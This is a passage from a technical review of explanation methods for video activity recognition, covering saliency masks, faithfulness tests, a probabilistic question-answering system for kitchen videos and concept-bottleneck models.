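The first two terms grow when the classifier loses confidence in its original noun or verb. The area terms penalise a mask only if it exceeds a set budget. STEP also penalises masks below the budget, so if the budget is half of the clip, a mask will grow to fill half even if a tenth would do. The roughness term favours connected regions over scattered dots. The last term stops the "where" mask from marking regions in frames that the classifier never receives because copies have replaced them. The λ values set the weight of each term, and the researchers chose them using separate clips.

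They tested the method on three datasets. Two of them, EPIC-Kitchens-55 and EGTEA Gaze+, contain kitchen videos filmed from the cook's viewpoint, with separate verb and noun labels. In one EGTEA clip that the classifier labelled "pour water", the "when" mask kept two of the eight frames, both showing a hand operating the tap above a pot. It dropped the frames in which the camera showed the whole sink or turned away. STEP marked different regions in nearly every frame, including the ones the mask dropped.

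The third dataset, Something-Something V2, gives each clip a single label, so there is no separate verb to guide the "when" mask. For this dataset, the researchers added a loss term that favours frames with a lot of optical flow, an estimate of how far pixels move between frames.

The "where" and "when" masks are not fully separate. On 200 EGTEA clips, Vasu and colleagues measured how strongly the noun and the verb each influenced each mask at the end of the search. In the median clip, the verb affected the "where" mask 85% as strongly as the noun did, and the noun affected the "when" mask 1.23 times as strongly as the verb did. A frame can therefore be bright in the "when" mask because it helps the classifier recognise the plate. The researchers accept that their measurements don't support a claim of clean separation.

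The optical-flow guidance also affects the result. On 50 Something-Something clips, the "when" mask had a correlation of 0.37 with the amount of movement in each frame. Without the guidance, the correlation was −0.21, and the mask kept 37.7% of frames instead of 67.1%. The classifier was the same in both cases, so some of the difference between bright and dark frames comes from the explanation method. (In the main results for this dataset, which cover 200 clips, the guided mask kept only 22.1% of frames, so the size also seems to vary a lot with the choice of clips.)

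### Deletion and insertion tests

Nobody knows the true contribution of each pixel, so researchers test saliency maps indirectly. In a deletion test, they remove parts of the video, starting with those the map scores highest, and record the classifier's confidence after each step. If the map is faithful, the confidence should drop quickly. The result is the area under the confidence curve, roughly the average confidence over all steps, and lower is better.

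Suppose we delete frames from the invented clip from most to least important, starting with frame 4, and replace each one with the nearest kept frame. The confidence might fall to 0.52, 0.38, 0.30, 0.28, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.10, an average of 0.28. If we start with the least important frame instead, it might be 0.90, 0.89, 0.88, 0.86, 0.80, 0.55 and 0.10, an average of 0.71.

An insertion test instead starts with an empty, blurred or frozen clip and restores the highest-scoring parts first, so a higher area under the curve is better.

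Vasu and colleagues ran both tests separately for regions and frames. They compared their two masks with STEP and with an older method called Extremal Perturbation, after adding a "when" mask to each. These are the deletion results and mask sizes for TSM, one of their two classifiers:

| Dataset | Method | Deletion, regions | Deletion, frames | Pixels kept | Frames kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
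| EPIC-Kitchens-55 | Two masks | 0.10 | 0.21 | 10.3% | 24.5% |
| | STEP | 0.20 | 0.62 | 70.2% | 89.8% |
| | Extremal Perturbation | 0.15 | 0.50 | 50.0% | 61.5% |
| EGTEA Gaze+ | Two masks | 0.27 | 0.25 | 12.4% | 37.9% |
| | STEP | 0.46 | 0.79 | 60.6% | 81.8% |
| | Extremal Perturbation | 0.41 | 0.77 | 50.5% | 61.6% |
| Something-Something V2 | Two masks | 0.11 | 0.11 | 22.8% | 22.1% |
| | STEP | 0.15 | 0.44 | 79.3% | 86.7% |
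| | Extremal Perturbation | 0.08 | 0.39 | 52.0% | 64.4% |

The two-mask method had the best deletion score in every column except regions on Something-Something, and its masks were much smaller. With TimeSformer, the other classifier, it had the best deletion scores throughout. However, the frame test may favor this method because both use the same nearest-frame replacement.

The researchers also removed all the frames in the "when" mask at once. With TSM, this changed the predicted verb in 82% of EGTEA clips, compared with 11% and 12% for the older methods. But with TimeSformer on Something-Something, the older methods did slightly better, at 46% and 48% compared with 42%.

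Frames can strongly influence a prediction without being sufficient for it. When the researchers kept only the selected frames and froze the rest, TSM gave the same verb in 99% of EGTEA clips but the same label in only 13% of Something-Something clips. Someone who saw only the bright frames of a clip whose label changed would be missing other frames that the original prediction depended on.

The two-mask method did worse on insertion, where methods with larger masks often came first. Vasu and colleagues argue that the insertion test favours large masks when each part is marked as simply important or unimportant. If one mask covers 10% of the pixels and another covers the same pixels plus a further 40%, the test restores the shared 10% first, and both score the same up to that point. The smaller mask doesn't rank the remaining pixels, so the test restores them in an arbitrary order and the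 confidence may hardly rise. With the larger mask, the test still has useful pixels to restore next, so the confidence keeps rising and the area under the confidence curve grows.

They derive a minimum for this advantage. If the two masks cover fractions a₁ and a₂ of the clip, and the curve for the larger one rises with a slope of at least s between these points, then:

difference in area ≥ ½ · s · (a₂ − a₁)²

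This is the area of the triangle between the rising curve and the flat one. With the masks above and a slope of 0.5, it comes to ½ × 0.5 × 0.4² = 0.04. The proof assumes that pixels outside a mask add nothing until the whole clip is restored, which is rarely true of real masks.

Vasu and colleagues' experiment with artificial masks gives better evidence. They enlarged the masks from 5% to 60% of the clip while keeping the share of well-chosen pixels constant. When half of the pixels were well chosen, the insertion score rose by 46.6%, from 0.303 to 0.444, while the deletion score improved by only 11.1%, from 0.252 to 0.224. Both scores therefore favour large masks, but the deletion score does so much less.

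Li and colleagues are more worried about deletion. They argue that removing pixels step by step tends to produce adversarial inputs, which change a network's output for reasons unrelated to what a person would see in them. The network's confidence may then collapse even though the deleted pixels weren't important. They also found that random maps scored higher than maps from real methods on some versions of these tests. To compare the tests, they propose measuring how often real methods beat random maps and how consistent each test's ranking of the methods is from clip to clip.

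This objection may apply less to blurred regions and copied frames than to the dataset's average pixel values, which Li and colleagues used. But Vasu and colleagues also show that a low deletion score can be misleading. When they made the λ₄ term very weak on Something-Something, the frame deletion score fell to an apparently excellent 0.026, even though the "when" mask had collapsed and the insertion score was only 0.042. It therefore makes sense to report both scores and the mask size.

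### Randomisation checks

A saliency map can look convincing even if it has nothing to do with what the classifier learned. For example, a program that highlights moving pixels would mark the hand and the plate in frames 3 to 5, and would do the same for an untrained network. Viewers who see only the map could not tell that it was unrelated to the classifier's training.

Randomising the network's learned parameters would expose such a program, because its maps would stay the same. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) describes three versions of this check, which randomise all the parameters at once, one layer after another cumulatively, or one layer while the others keep their learned values.

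*Adaptive occlusion sensitivity analysis for visually explaining video recognition networks* (2022) applies the check to a video method that hides moving patches of the clip. The researchers randomised a network one layer at a time, from the output back to the first, and the maps degraded as expected. Passing the check shows that the maps depend on the network's learned parameters, but the maps can still highlight the wrong frames.

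The result also depends on the images used for the check. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes images with several objects, only one of which determined the label, so the researchers knew what a good map should highlight. Two gradient methods passed under these conditions, and the researchers concluded that the check gave no reason to prefer either one. A method that passes on one set of clips may therefore fail on another.

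### Six methods and six experts

Removal-based methods differ in how they divide the clip, how much they hide at a time, what they replace it with, and how they turn the results into scores. In REVEX, Gaya-Morey and colleagues adapted six of these methods to video and kept as many other choices as possible the same. All six replaced the hidden parts with blur. They applied these six and four existing methods to 30 clips from each of three datasets, using three classifiers, which gave 2,700 explanations.

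In *Exploración de las preferencias de usuarios expertos sobre las regiones de importancia* ("Exploring expert users' preferences about regions of importance", 2025), the same group later asked six AI experts to rate the six methods. The experts saw each clip with its label and a heat map, and rated how reasonable the highlighted regions seemed, from −2 to +2. Each expert rated 1,080 explanations without knowing which method had produced them.

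The table combines both studies, with the test scores averaged over the three classifiers:

| Method | How it scores a region | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Expert rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video LIME | Hides random sets of regions and fits a simple linear model to the results | 0.17 | 0.78 | 0.54 |
| Video RISE | Averages the confidence over random masks that leave the region visible | 0.21 | 0.72 | 1.39 |
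| Video Kernel-SHAP | Estimates the region's average contribution across combinations of regions | 0.22 | 0.72 | 0.36 |
| Video LOCO | Hides only that region | 0.29 | 0.67 | −0.09 |
| Video SOS | Moves a blurred block through the clip | 0.34 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Video UP | Hides everything except that region | 0.45 | 0.53 | −0.81 |

Video UP came last on all three measures, probably because it hides nearly the whole clip and leaves the classifier with almost nothing to recognise. LIME had the best deletion and insertion scores, but the experts clearly preferred RISE. Gaya-Morey and colleagues suggest that the experts liked RISE's smooth-edged patches and their placement over the person performing the activity. These features make a map more meaningful to a viewer without making it more faithful to the classifier.

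REVEX makes a similar comparison with human expectations, checking on one dataset whether the highest-scoring point fell inside a box drawn around the person. The best combination of method and classifier achieved this in only 53% of clips. In a video of cricket bowling, several methods highlighted the wicket, which is a sensible clue for cricket. The test counted this as a failure because the wicket was outside the box.

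The expert ratings are little evidence of how people without training in machine learning would respond, because the participants knew what a heat map represents and had at least two years of experience with explanation methods. A care worker might take a bright patch to mean that the activity takes place there, or that the system is especially sure about that spot. Care workers may also know better than AI experts which movements matter when someone gets out of bed, and might find different regions reasonable. The researchers leave the effect of expertise to future work.

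The study would have had limits even with lay participants. The experts only gave ratings and didn't have to decide whether to accept a label. All the clips were also correctly classified, so the study couldn't test whether a heat map helps anyone notice a mistake. A map that looks reasonable on a wrong label might even make the mistake harder to spot.

Some studies of how well such maps help users have had mixed results, though they used still images. Gaya-Morey and colleagues cite two of them. In one, by Selvaraju and colleagues, Grad-CAM helped untrained users tell a stronger network from a weaker one, even when both made the same predictions. In the other, by Alqaraawi and colleagues, saliency maps gave people only limited help in predicting what a network would output for new images.

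### How to read a bright frame

If the method is faithful, a bright frame had a relatively large influence on the classifier's score for a particular label, but this doesn't prove that the activity took place. If the person in the invented clip had lowered a flat lid and the classifier had still answered "put down plate", frames 3 to 5 could be just as bright, because the downward movement would have contributed to the wrong label in the same way. Vasu and colleagues warn against using confident-looking maps to justify incorrect predictions.

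The colours can also exaggerate small differences. In both studies by Gaya-Morey and colleagues, the software stretched each explanation's scores to fill the whole colour range. If replacing the most important frame in a clip lowers the confidence by only 0.02, that frame can look as bright as one that lowers it by 0.38 in another clip. Users can't compare brightness between clips unless the display also shows the actual loss of confidence. The researchers also removed negative scores, so regions that counted against the label looked the same as regions that made no difference.

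A dark frame may still show something relevant. The classifier may have used the same evidence from a neighbouring frame, or relied on something else, such as the background. So a user checking whether an activity is missing from a recording can't skip the dark parts.

Bright frames are still a useful place to start looking, especially in a long recording. In the plate example, the user can play frames 3 to 5 and check whether the object is a plate and whether the hand lets go of it. If the object is a lid, the label is wrong, and the bright frames suggest that the downward movement may have caused the error.

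## Explaining answers with segments, ranked activities and scores

The kitchen question-answering system places a second model between the image network and the user so that it can name the other labels that came close to being chosen and answer questions about a whole video. A saliency map can do neither, though it can mark the frames that led to a label such as "put down plate". The system's developers have described it four times. *Explainable Activity Recognition in Videos* (Roy, Shanbhag and colleagues, 2019) presents a first version, and Nourani and colleagues used an updated one in their 2020 experiment. *Explainable Activity Recognition in Videos: Lessons Learned* (Roy, Nourani and colleagues, 2021) gives an overview, and Roy and colleagues published the fullest account in 2023. These accounts differ on some points that affect how far a user can rely on the answers.

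### What a user can ask

The system treats an activity as a triple of action, object and location, such as (cut, carrot, cutting board). Every activity needs an action, but the object or location can be "none", as in walking. The 28 labels consist of 12 actions, 7 objects, 8 locations and one label for "none". A question is also a triple, and the user can leave parts of it open, as in "Did the person cut anything?"

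The labels come from TACoS, a collection of cooking videos with one person in each. Annotators described every stretch of these videos in some detail. For example, one annotation in the 2019 paper records that in frames 781 to 1098 a person took a cutting board out of a drawer by hand and put it on the counter. The triples omit some of this detail, including the tool, so a user can't ask whether the cook sliced something with a knife or a peeler. The 2019 version also assumes one major activity per frame and ignores minor ones, so if a cook stirs a pot with one hand and adds salt with the other, one of the two activities is left out.

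### Cutset networks

The image network is GoogLeNet, which has 22 layers and had already learned to classify ordinary photographs. The second model treats the network's labels for each frame as readings that may contain errors. It trains on frames that have labels from both the network and the annotators, so it can learn how the two differ. For example, if the network often labels frames "cut" and "cutting board" but misses the carrot, the second model can learn to add "carrot".

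To do this, the model needs the probabilities of different combinations of labels. With 28 labels, there are 2²⁸ combinations, or about 268 million, but only 60,313 training frames. A cutset network, introduced in *Cutset Networks* (Rahman, Kothalkar and Gogate, 2014), stores the probabilities much more compactly. Its top part is a decision tree that splits on one label at a time. Each branch ends in a Chow-Liu tree, a simple network that covers the remaining labels and links each one to at most one "parent" label.

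Suppose the first split is on "cut", and 30% of frames show cutting. (These numbers are invented.) On that branch, "carrot" has a probability of 0.5. If there is a carrot, "cutting board" has a probability of 0.9 and "no sink" a probability of 0.98. The probability of the whole combination is the product:

P(cut, carrot, cutting board, no sink) = 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.98 ≈ 0.13

The branch for frames without cutting has its own Chow-Liu tree, which might link the carrot to the sink instead, because people wash carrots there. A single tree for all frames would have to use the same links in both situations.

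The links come from the training data. For every pair of labels A and B, the learning program calculates the mutual information, which measures how much knowing one label reveals about the other:

MI(A, B) = Σ P(a, b) · log [P(a, b) / (P(a) · P(b))]

The sum covers the four combinations of the two labels being present or absent, and it is zero if the labels are unrelated. The program then connects all the labels without loops, choosing the set of links with the highest total. As *Bayesian Structure Scores for Probabilistic Circuits* (2023) recounts, Chow and Liu proved in 1968 that this tree fits the data at least as well as any other tree. For the splits at the top, the program picks the label with the highest total mutual information, separates the frames with that label from those without it, and repeats this on each group. It stops when a group has too few frames or the tree reaches a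 set depth.

This structure makes two calculations fast and exact. One gives the probability of a single label, such as "carrot", whatever the other labels are (its marginal probability). The other finds the most probable combination of labels. The time each takes grows in proportion to the size of the network. For many other probabilistic models, exact calculations can take impractically long, so software has to approximate the answers.

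The network described so far would give the same probabilities for every frame. The kitchen system uses a conditional cutset network, which replaces each fixed number with a small classifier that takes the image network's labels as its input. For "cut", this could be a logistic regression:

P(cut | x) = σ(w₀ + w₁x₁ + … + w₂₈x₂₈)

Each x is 1 if the image network output that label and 0 if it didn't. The weights w come from the training data, and σ converts the sum into a number between 0 and 1. The 0.3 in the example might therefore rise to 0.95 in a frame where the image network outputs both "cut" and "cutting board".

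### Using the previous frame

A carrot on a cutting board is usually still there in the next frame. To use this, the researchers added the previous frame's labels as a further input, which makes the model a dynamic conditional cutset network. If x₁ to x_T now stand for the image network's labels in frames 1 to T, and y₁ to y_T for the true labels, the model is:

P(y₁, …, y_T | x₁, …, x_T) = P(y₁ | x₁) × P(y₂ | x₂, y₁) × … × P(y_T | x_T, y_T₋₁)

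The first factor is a conditional cutset network for the opening frame, and a second one supplies all the other factors. This assumes that once the previous frame's labels are known, the frames before it don't matter, and that the same rules hold throughout the video.

Under this formula, later frames cannot change the probabilities for earlier ones. Whatever the labels in one frame are, the probabilities of all possible labels in the next frame add up to one, so the later factors cancel out when the model calculates the probability of "carrot" in an earlier frame. If a hand hides the carrot for two seconds and then moves away, the model can't use the clear view to label those two seconds, the way a person rewinding the video could.

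The system also has only probabilities for the previous frame's labels, not the true labels, so an exact calculation might have to carry forward the probability of every possible combination. *Dynamic Cutset Networks* (Roy, Rahman and colleagues, 2021) shows that exact inference over time is intractable if the conditional networks can take any form. It also describes a constrained version that allows exact inference under certain conditions, but the kitchen system uses an approximation called particle filtering.

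A particle is one complete guess at the labels. For the first frame, the system draws 100 guesses at random, with probable combinations coming up more often. It then treats each guess as the true labels for the first frame and draws a new guess for the second, taking into account the image network's output for that second frame. It repeats this step for each frame until the end of the video.

The system's calculations are therefore exact within a frame, given any one guess about the previous frame, but approximate across frames. If it estimated a 60% probability by counting how many of 100 independent guesses contained a carrot, the typical error would be √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100), or about five percentage points. It instead computes the component scores by averaging the exact probabilities from the 100 versions of the network, which should make the error smaller. Users still have little reason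 to give weight to the difference between 60% and 62%.

### From five frames to a yes

The invented five-frame video from the first section shows how the system turns these probabilities into an answer. It uses pairs of action and object instead of triples:

| Frame | Image network's labels | Most probable activity | Runner-up | Segment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cut, carrot | cut carrot (0.87) | eat carrot (0.10) | A |
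| 2 | cut | cut carrot (0.75) | cut, no object (0.17) | A |
| 3 | carrot | cut carrot (0.91) | cut, no object (0.07) | A |
| 4 | eat | eat carrot (0.79) | cut carrot (0.08) | B |
| 5 | eat, carrot | eat carrot (0.82) | cut, no object (0.05) | B |

The system does this once, when it receives the video, and stores the segments with their scores in a database. When a user asks whether the person ate a carrot, the system compares the question with the most probable activity in each segment. Segment A doesn't match, but segment B does, so the system answers yes and shows frames 4 and 5.

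The user also sees a ranked list, with "eat carrot" first and "cut carrot" second, and a score for each component, averaged over the segment. "Carrot" scored 0.7 in frame 4 and 0.9 in frame 5, so its score is 0.8. "Eat" averages 0.95 and "cut" 0.15, which the researchers round to 1.0 and 0.2. Of these two frames, the image network detected a carrot only in frame 5, so the 0.7 for frame 4 comes from the second model.

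The numbers in this example are slightly inconsistent. In frame 4, "eat carrot" has a probability of 0.79, but "carrot" alone has only 0.7. A combination can't be more probable than one of its parts, so a real model should not produce these values, except through small approximation errors.

Only the most probable activity in each segment counts towards a yes answer. If a segment's ranked list has "cut carrot" at 0.46 and "peel carrot" at 0.44, the answer to "Did the person peel a carrot?" is no, although the two scores are almost equal. The 2019 paper describes a different rule, under which a frame counts if the activity's probability exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 0.8, only frame 5 of the example would support a yes answer about eating, and frame 2 would drop out of the cutting segment.

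The 2021 overview also mentions a list of related terms that links "slice" to "cut" and helps the system choose which segments to show. This may reduce the problem of near-synonyms, since someone who asks about slicing could at least see the cutting segment. The 2023 paper describes only exact matches between components, so it is unclear whether the later system still used the list.

### Partial matches for a no

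If no segment matches completely, the system answers no and looks for segments that match two of the three components. Roy and colleagues give the example of a question about taking a knife out of a drawer. The system might show someone taking a peeler out of the drawer, or a knife out of a cupboard. If it finds neither, it looks for segments that match one component, such as washing a knife in the sink or taking a carrot out of the fridge. If that fails too, it reports that it found no segments. The 2019 version would instead have shown the most likely activity in the video.

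Two-part matches are useful when the system has got one component wrong. Suppose the cook cuts an orange on a board and the system labels the orange a carrot. Asked whether the cook cuts an orange, the system answers no but shows the segment it labelled (cut, carrot, cutting board). A user who watches the segment will see the orange and can correct the answer. Single-component matches are much less helpful. A user who asked about a knife learns little from a segment in which the cook takes a carrot out of the fridge, and may conclude that the system misunderstood the question.

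### The screen

The user sees a video player with the question and the system's answer. Under the progress bar, a coloured bar marks each relevant segment, and its width shows how long the segment lasts. When the user clicks a bar, the video jumps to the start of that segment. The system selects the first segment automatically. To the right, the screen lists the three most probable combinations for the selected segment and shows their component scores as small bar charts. The researchers kept the display simple to avoid overwhelming people. Seven people with experience of AI tried the 2019 version. They found the segments very helpful but had mixed opinions of the lists and scores.

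The component scores are probabilities. A score of 60% for "carrot" means that the second model gives an average probability of 60% over the segment that a carrot is involved. Nourani and colleagues describe the scores as the contribution of each label, which could lead a user to read them like the saliency scores in the previous section, but they don't show how much a label influenced the answer. Averaging can also hide changes, since 60% throughout a segment gives the same score as 80% in the first half and 40% in the second.

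The 2021 overview acknowledges that the interface draws more attention to activities that the system wrongly reports than to those it misses. A missed activity has no bar of its own unless it appears as a partial match. The same researchers later built a debugging tool, DETOXER, partly to correct this imbalance.

### Accuracy with and without the second model

Roy and colleagues measured accuracy with the Jaccard index, which rises with the overlap between predicted and true labels, and the Hamming loss, the share of label decisions that are wrong.

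If the true labels are "cut", "carrot" and "cutting board", and the system predicts "cut", "orange" and "cutting board", two labels appear in both sets and four appear in at least one, so the Jaccard index is 2/4 = 0.5. Two of the 28 labels are wrong, because "carrot" is missing and "orange" shouldn't be there, so the Hamming loss is 2/28, or about 0.07. A good system has a high Jaccard index and a low Hamming loss.

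The researchers tested the system on the cooking videos and on the laboratory videos, a collection called Wetlab, for which they used 57 labels:

| Version of the system | Cooking: Jaccard index | Cooking: Hamming loss | Laboratory: Jaccard index | Laboratory: Hamming loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image network alone | 0.8608 | 0.1392 | 0.6299 | 0.0142 |
| With second model, each frame separately | 0.8559 | 0.1286 | 0.7564 | 0.0118 |
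| With second model and previous frame | 0.8674 | 0.1160 | 0.8308 | 0.0083 |

The second model made a large difference in the laboratory. Roy and colleagues suggest that the image network had trouble there because most of the objects are test tubes and bottles, which look more alike than a carrot and a plate. They also point to the number of labels, which is twice as high. The action and the previous frame may then help identify which bottle it is. However, only six of the twelve laboratory videos had annotations. The researchers trained the system on five and tested it on one, so the result could depend a lot on that recording.

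On the cooking videos, the full system's gain over the image network is so small that it is hard to be sure of. The image network's score is the same in all four accounts, but the full system's Jaccard index is 0.8628 in 2019, 0.8687 in 2020 and 0.8674 in 2021 and 2023. The lowest and highest of these differ by 0.0059, nearly as much as the 0.0066 gain in the final version.

The 2021 overview gives more detail on the cooking videos by counting how many of the three components were right in each frame:

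| Components right | Image network alone | With second model, each frame separately | With second model and previous frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one | 93.4% | 96.8% | 96.9% |
| At least two | 85.6% | 90.0% | 92.0% |
| All three | 79.2% | 79.6% | 81.7% |

The second model cut the share of frames with no correct components from 6.7% to 3.1%. The share with all three components correct improved much less, and those frames matter most for a question about a complete triple.

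These figures also give a rough idea of how often partial matches could reveal a mistake. In the full system, 18.3% of frames have at least one wrong component. Just over half of these (10.3% of all frames) have only one, so a question about what really happened would still match the other two. If the same proportion holds for segments, a user who watches every segment that matches two components after the system wrongly answers "no" could find the activity in about half of cases, though they may also have to look through other segments that match equally well.

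### Two problems with the reported scores

The 2020 and 2023 papers differ on whether the test frames came from the same 17 videos as the training frames or from three separate ones. The frame counts match, and the image network's scores are identical to four decimal places, so the researchers probably used the same split both times and described it wrongly in one paper.

The 2023 description seems more likely. At 25 frames a second, 9,355 frames last a little over six minutes, which fits three videos of the usual two-minute length. The second model also needs consecutive frames, so the researchers probably didn't pick single test frames at random. But they could have taken a continuous stretch from each of the 17 videos, which would fit the 2020 description.

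The difference matters to anyone who wants to use the system on new footage. Only testing on separate videos can show how well it would work with another cook, though three videos would still be a small test.

The other problem is the Hamming loss on the cooking videos, which is too high to fit the Jaccard index, as the second section noted for the 2020 figure. The image network's two scores, 0.8608 and 0.1392, also add up to exactly one, and the definitions give no reason for this. The number of wrong labels in a frame equals the number in either set minus the number in both, so:

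1 − Jaccard index = wrong labels / labels in either

The Hamming loss has the same numerator, but it should divide by all 28 labels, so the two scores should normally add up to less than one. In the laboratory scores, by contrast, a Hamming loss of 0.0142 with 57 labels means 0.8 wrong labels per frame, which is plausible with a Jaccard index of 0.63.

When the researchers calculated the network's Hamming loss on the cooking videos, they may have divided by the number of labels that were either predicted or correct. That would make the Hamming loss and the Jaccard index add up to one, but it doesn't explain the scores with the second model, which add up to 0.9845 and 0.9834. Until someone recalculates the scores from the original predictions, the Jaccard index is the safer guide to accuracy on the cooking videos, and the Hamming losses of the two collections aren't reliably comparable.

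### How faithful the explanations are

Roy and colleagues claim that their explanations are faithful to the model because the same probabilistic model produces both the answer and the explanation. The claim is largely true for the second model. When the system answers yes, the top-ranked activity is the one that matched the question.

The claim doesn't extend to the image network. One network might recognise carrots by their shape, while another reports a carrot whenever it detects something orange. If both give the same labels for a particular video, the second model, which takes those labels as input, produces the same segments, rankings and scores. The user couldn't tell from these that one of the networks would mistake an orange for a carrot. In the 2021 overview, Roy and colleagues state that they aimed to explain the system as a whole in terms of its labels, not the network at the level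 of pixels.

The image network's confidence can also get lost between the two models. In the five-frame example, it passes on only ones and zeros, so a carrot that barely reached the threshold is recorded the same way as an obvious one. (The 2021 overview calls the input "soft evidence", which may mean that some version passed on the scores themselves.) With ones and zeros, a 60% score for "carrot" reflects what the second model learned from training frames with similar labels, but a user could easily think it measures how clearly the carrot is visible in this video.

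Even the second model's reasoning is mostly hidden from the user. In frame 2 of the example, it gives "carrot" a probability of 0.8 although the image network reported no carrot. An expert could look up the weights to find out whether this came from the previous frame or from the word "cut", but a cook or a care worker sees only the result. The 2019 paper describes the model as interpretable to "an expert user" who knows some graph theory and probability theory.

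This makes it hard to trace an error to its source. Roy and colleagues suggest that users might notice that the system recognises oranges accurately only when a knife and a cutting board are in view. This pattern could have two causes. The image network may fail to detect an orange without those objects in view, or it may detect the orange and the second model may then remove the label because the combination is unusual. Showing the network's original labels next to the corrected ones would distinguish the two.

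The second possibility is a particular concern in a laboratory, where the purpose is to check that technicians follow the protocol. A model that changes labels to fit familiar combinations could label an unusual mistake, such as pouring from the wrong bottle, as the correct step. Average accuracy might still go up, because most steps in most videos are routine. The Jaccard index and Hamming loss can't show whether the model mislabels such mistakes, since they count errors in routine and dangerous steps equally.

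Researchers could test for it by filming deliberate mistakes and comparing the labels before and after correction. The public version of the kitchen system isn't suitable for such tests. The overview of XAITK's *Explainable Video Activity Recognition Demo* describes users uploading a video and asking a question about it, but according to its list of limitations, the tool only supports pre-defined questions and videos.

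## Explaining motion, objects and scenes as separate concepts

A classifier can label a clip "swimming" because of the swimmer's stroke or because of the pool. If it relies on the pool, it may give the same label to someone standing in the shallow end. A heat map that covers both the swimmer and the water doesn't show which mattered. Separate masks for where and when narrow this down, and the kitchen system's triples name an action, an object and a location. But neither shows whether the network recognised the action by its movement.

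### How much video models depend on appearance

Kowal, Siam and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying and Learning Static vs. Dynamic Information in Deep Spatiotemporal Networks*, measured what the units inside a network respond to. They made pairs of videos with the same movement but different colours and textures, and other pairs with the same appearance but the frames in a different order. If a unit gives similar outputs for the first kind of pair, it responds to movement (dynamic information). If it does so for the second kind, it responds to appearance (static information). The researchers turned the average correlations, r, into a share for each layer of the network:

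dynamic share = e^r(dynamic) / (e^r(dynamic) + e^r(static) + e^1)

The last term stands for two identical videos, which have a correlation of 1. In the last layer of SlowOnly, a network trained on Kinetics, a large collection of human activity videos, the static share was 38.4% and the dynamic share 21.4%. The dynamic share is less impressive than it looks, because a layer that ignored movement completely would still score about 16%. Under the formula, these shares correspond to correlations of about 0.95 for appearance and 0.37 for movement.

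The training videos affect a network's static and dynamic shares. After training on Kinetics, FastOnly, a network that takes 32 frames instead of 8, had a static share of 30.9% and a dynamic share of 27.3%. After training on Something-Something V2, where many labels differ only in the direction of movement, it had a static share of 23.0% and a dynamic share of 28.5%.

These shares describe what a network encodes, which may not be what determines the label. In *Seeing Beyond the Scene*, Zhou, Chung and Russakovsky (2025) tested the labels directly, using videos that show a person from one activity against the background of another. SlowOnly predicted the person's activity in 11.7% of cases and the background's in 26.2%. CLIP, an image model that received only the middle frame, did worse. When the background came from a video of someone cutting a pineapple, CLIP predicted "cutting pineapple"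 70.4% of the time and never predicted the person's real activity. Video-language models, which take more frames and produce text answers, also relied on the background, but less.

The pasted videos are artificial, and in ordinary footage the background is often good evidence. When Zhou and colleagues gave SlowOnly the person without the background, its accuracy on normal videos fell from 49.9% to 23.5%. Users therefore can't dismiss a label just because it depends on the scene, but they need to know when it does so they can watch for misleading scenes.

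Objects can mislead a classifier in the same way. Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Why Can't I Open My Drawer?*, trained a model on clips in which each verb appeared with a particular object, then tested it on new combinations. It still recognised the objects, but its accuracy on the verbs fell below chance because it kept predicting the verb it had learned with that object. The training set was deliberately extreme, but they also found that models with ordinary training confused opening with closing when the combination of verb and object was new. They suggest that objects are easier to learn because a drawer is recognisable in one frame, while recognising that someone is opening it takes several.

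The scene's effect varies a lot between activities. *Identifying Ethical Biases in Action Recognition Models* (2026) tests models on computer-generated people performing the same actions in three outdoor scenes. An autumn park made the models favour a few labels, such as golf, whatever the person was doing. For jogging and cartwheels, the scene made little difference.

### Concept bottlenecks

A concept bottleneck model is designed to make this kind of dependence visible. It first scores the video on a list of concepts, such as "pool" or an overarm stroke, and then computes the label from those scores alone. The second step is usually a weighted sum:

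score for a label = Σ (concept score × weight of the concept for that label)

Each product is one concept's contribution. In this invented example, the clip shows someone wading through a pool:

| Concept | Concept score | Weight for "swim" | Contribution to "swim" | Weight for "wade" | Contribution to "wade" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overarm stroke | 0.2 | 3.0 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| Upright walking | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 | 0.80 |
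| Pool | 0.9 | 2.0 | 1.80 | 1.5 | 1.35 |
| Total | | | 2.40 | | 2.15 |

The model wrongly predicts "swim", and the pool accounts for three quarters of that label's score. If the user switches the pool concept off, the totals fall to 0.60 for "swim" and 0.80 for "wade", so the prediction changes to "wade". But the pool also adds 1.35 to "wade", so it favours "swim" over "wade" by only 0.45. A display that lists only the contributions to the winning label would exaggerate this effect.

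As in the kitchen system, the explanation is faithful only to the second step, which computes the label from the concept scores alone. The network that produces those scores is still opaque.

Post-hoc methods look for concepts in an already trained classifier instead. Vasu and colleagues describe one of them, VTCD, which Matthew Kowal and others published in 2024. It finds recurring "tubes", regions that continue through several frames, and measures how much each group of tubes affects the predictions. But a tube, like a patch on a heat map, can mix several kinds of evidence. *Disentangled Concepts Speak Louder Than Words* uses the example of a baseball swing. A tube there could include the twisting torso, the player's jersey and the field.

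Other methods train a bottleneck for video from the start. According to Vasu and colleagues, MoTIF follows each concept over time, so its explanations can show when an object or action contributed. DANCE instead separates concepts into motion, objects and scenes. To find motion concepts, it takes short clips around key moments in the training videos, estimates the positions of the person's joints, and groups similar sequences of poses, treating each group as one concept. It gets object and scene concepts by asking GPT-4o, a language model, what usually appears with each activity.

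This structure lets people correct the model. In one clip, DANCE labeled a cricket shot as a table tennis shot, largely because of the scene concept "table tennis club", and gave the right label once the researchers switched that concept off. They also found that the model gave a relevant movement zero weight in predicting "volleyball spiking". On videos with altered backgrounds, raising this weight to 1 corrected 98 labels and introduced one new error. The researchers, who knew the right labels, made these corrections themselves.

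### Paths of movement as concepts

Poses can't represent a cup sliding across a table or a ball rolling away. *TraCE*, which has several authors in common with DANCE, replaces them with the paths of moving points, whether the points belong to a person or an object. The method has seven steps:

1. Take a short clip, usually 16 frames, from the middle of each of several segments of every training video.
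2. Estimate the optical flow and follow points from frame to frame by adding up their movements. A 16-frame path has 15 steps, each with a horizontal and a vertical part, so 30 numbers describe it.
3. Discard paths that start in the background, then keep the 5% of the remaining paths with the most movement.
4. Cluster similar paths from all the training videos. Each cluster becomes a motion concept.
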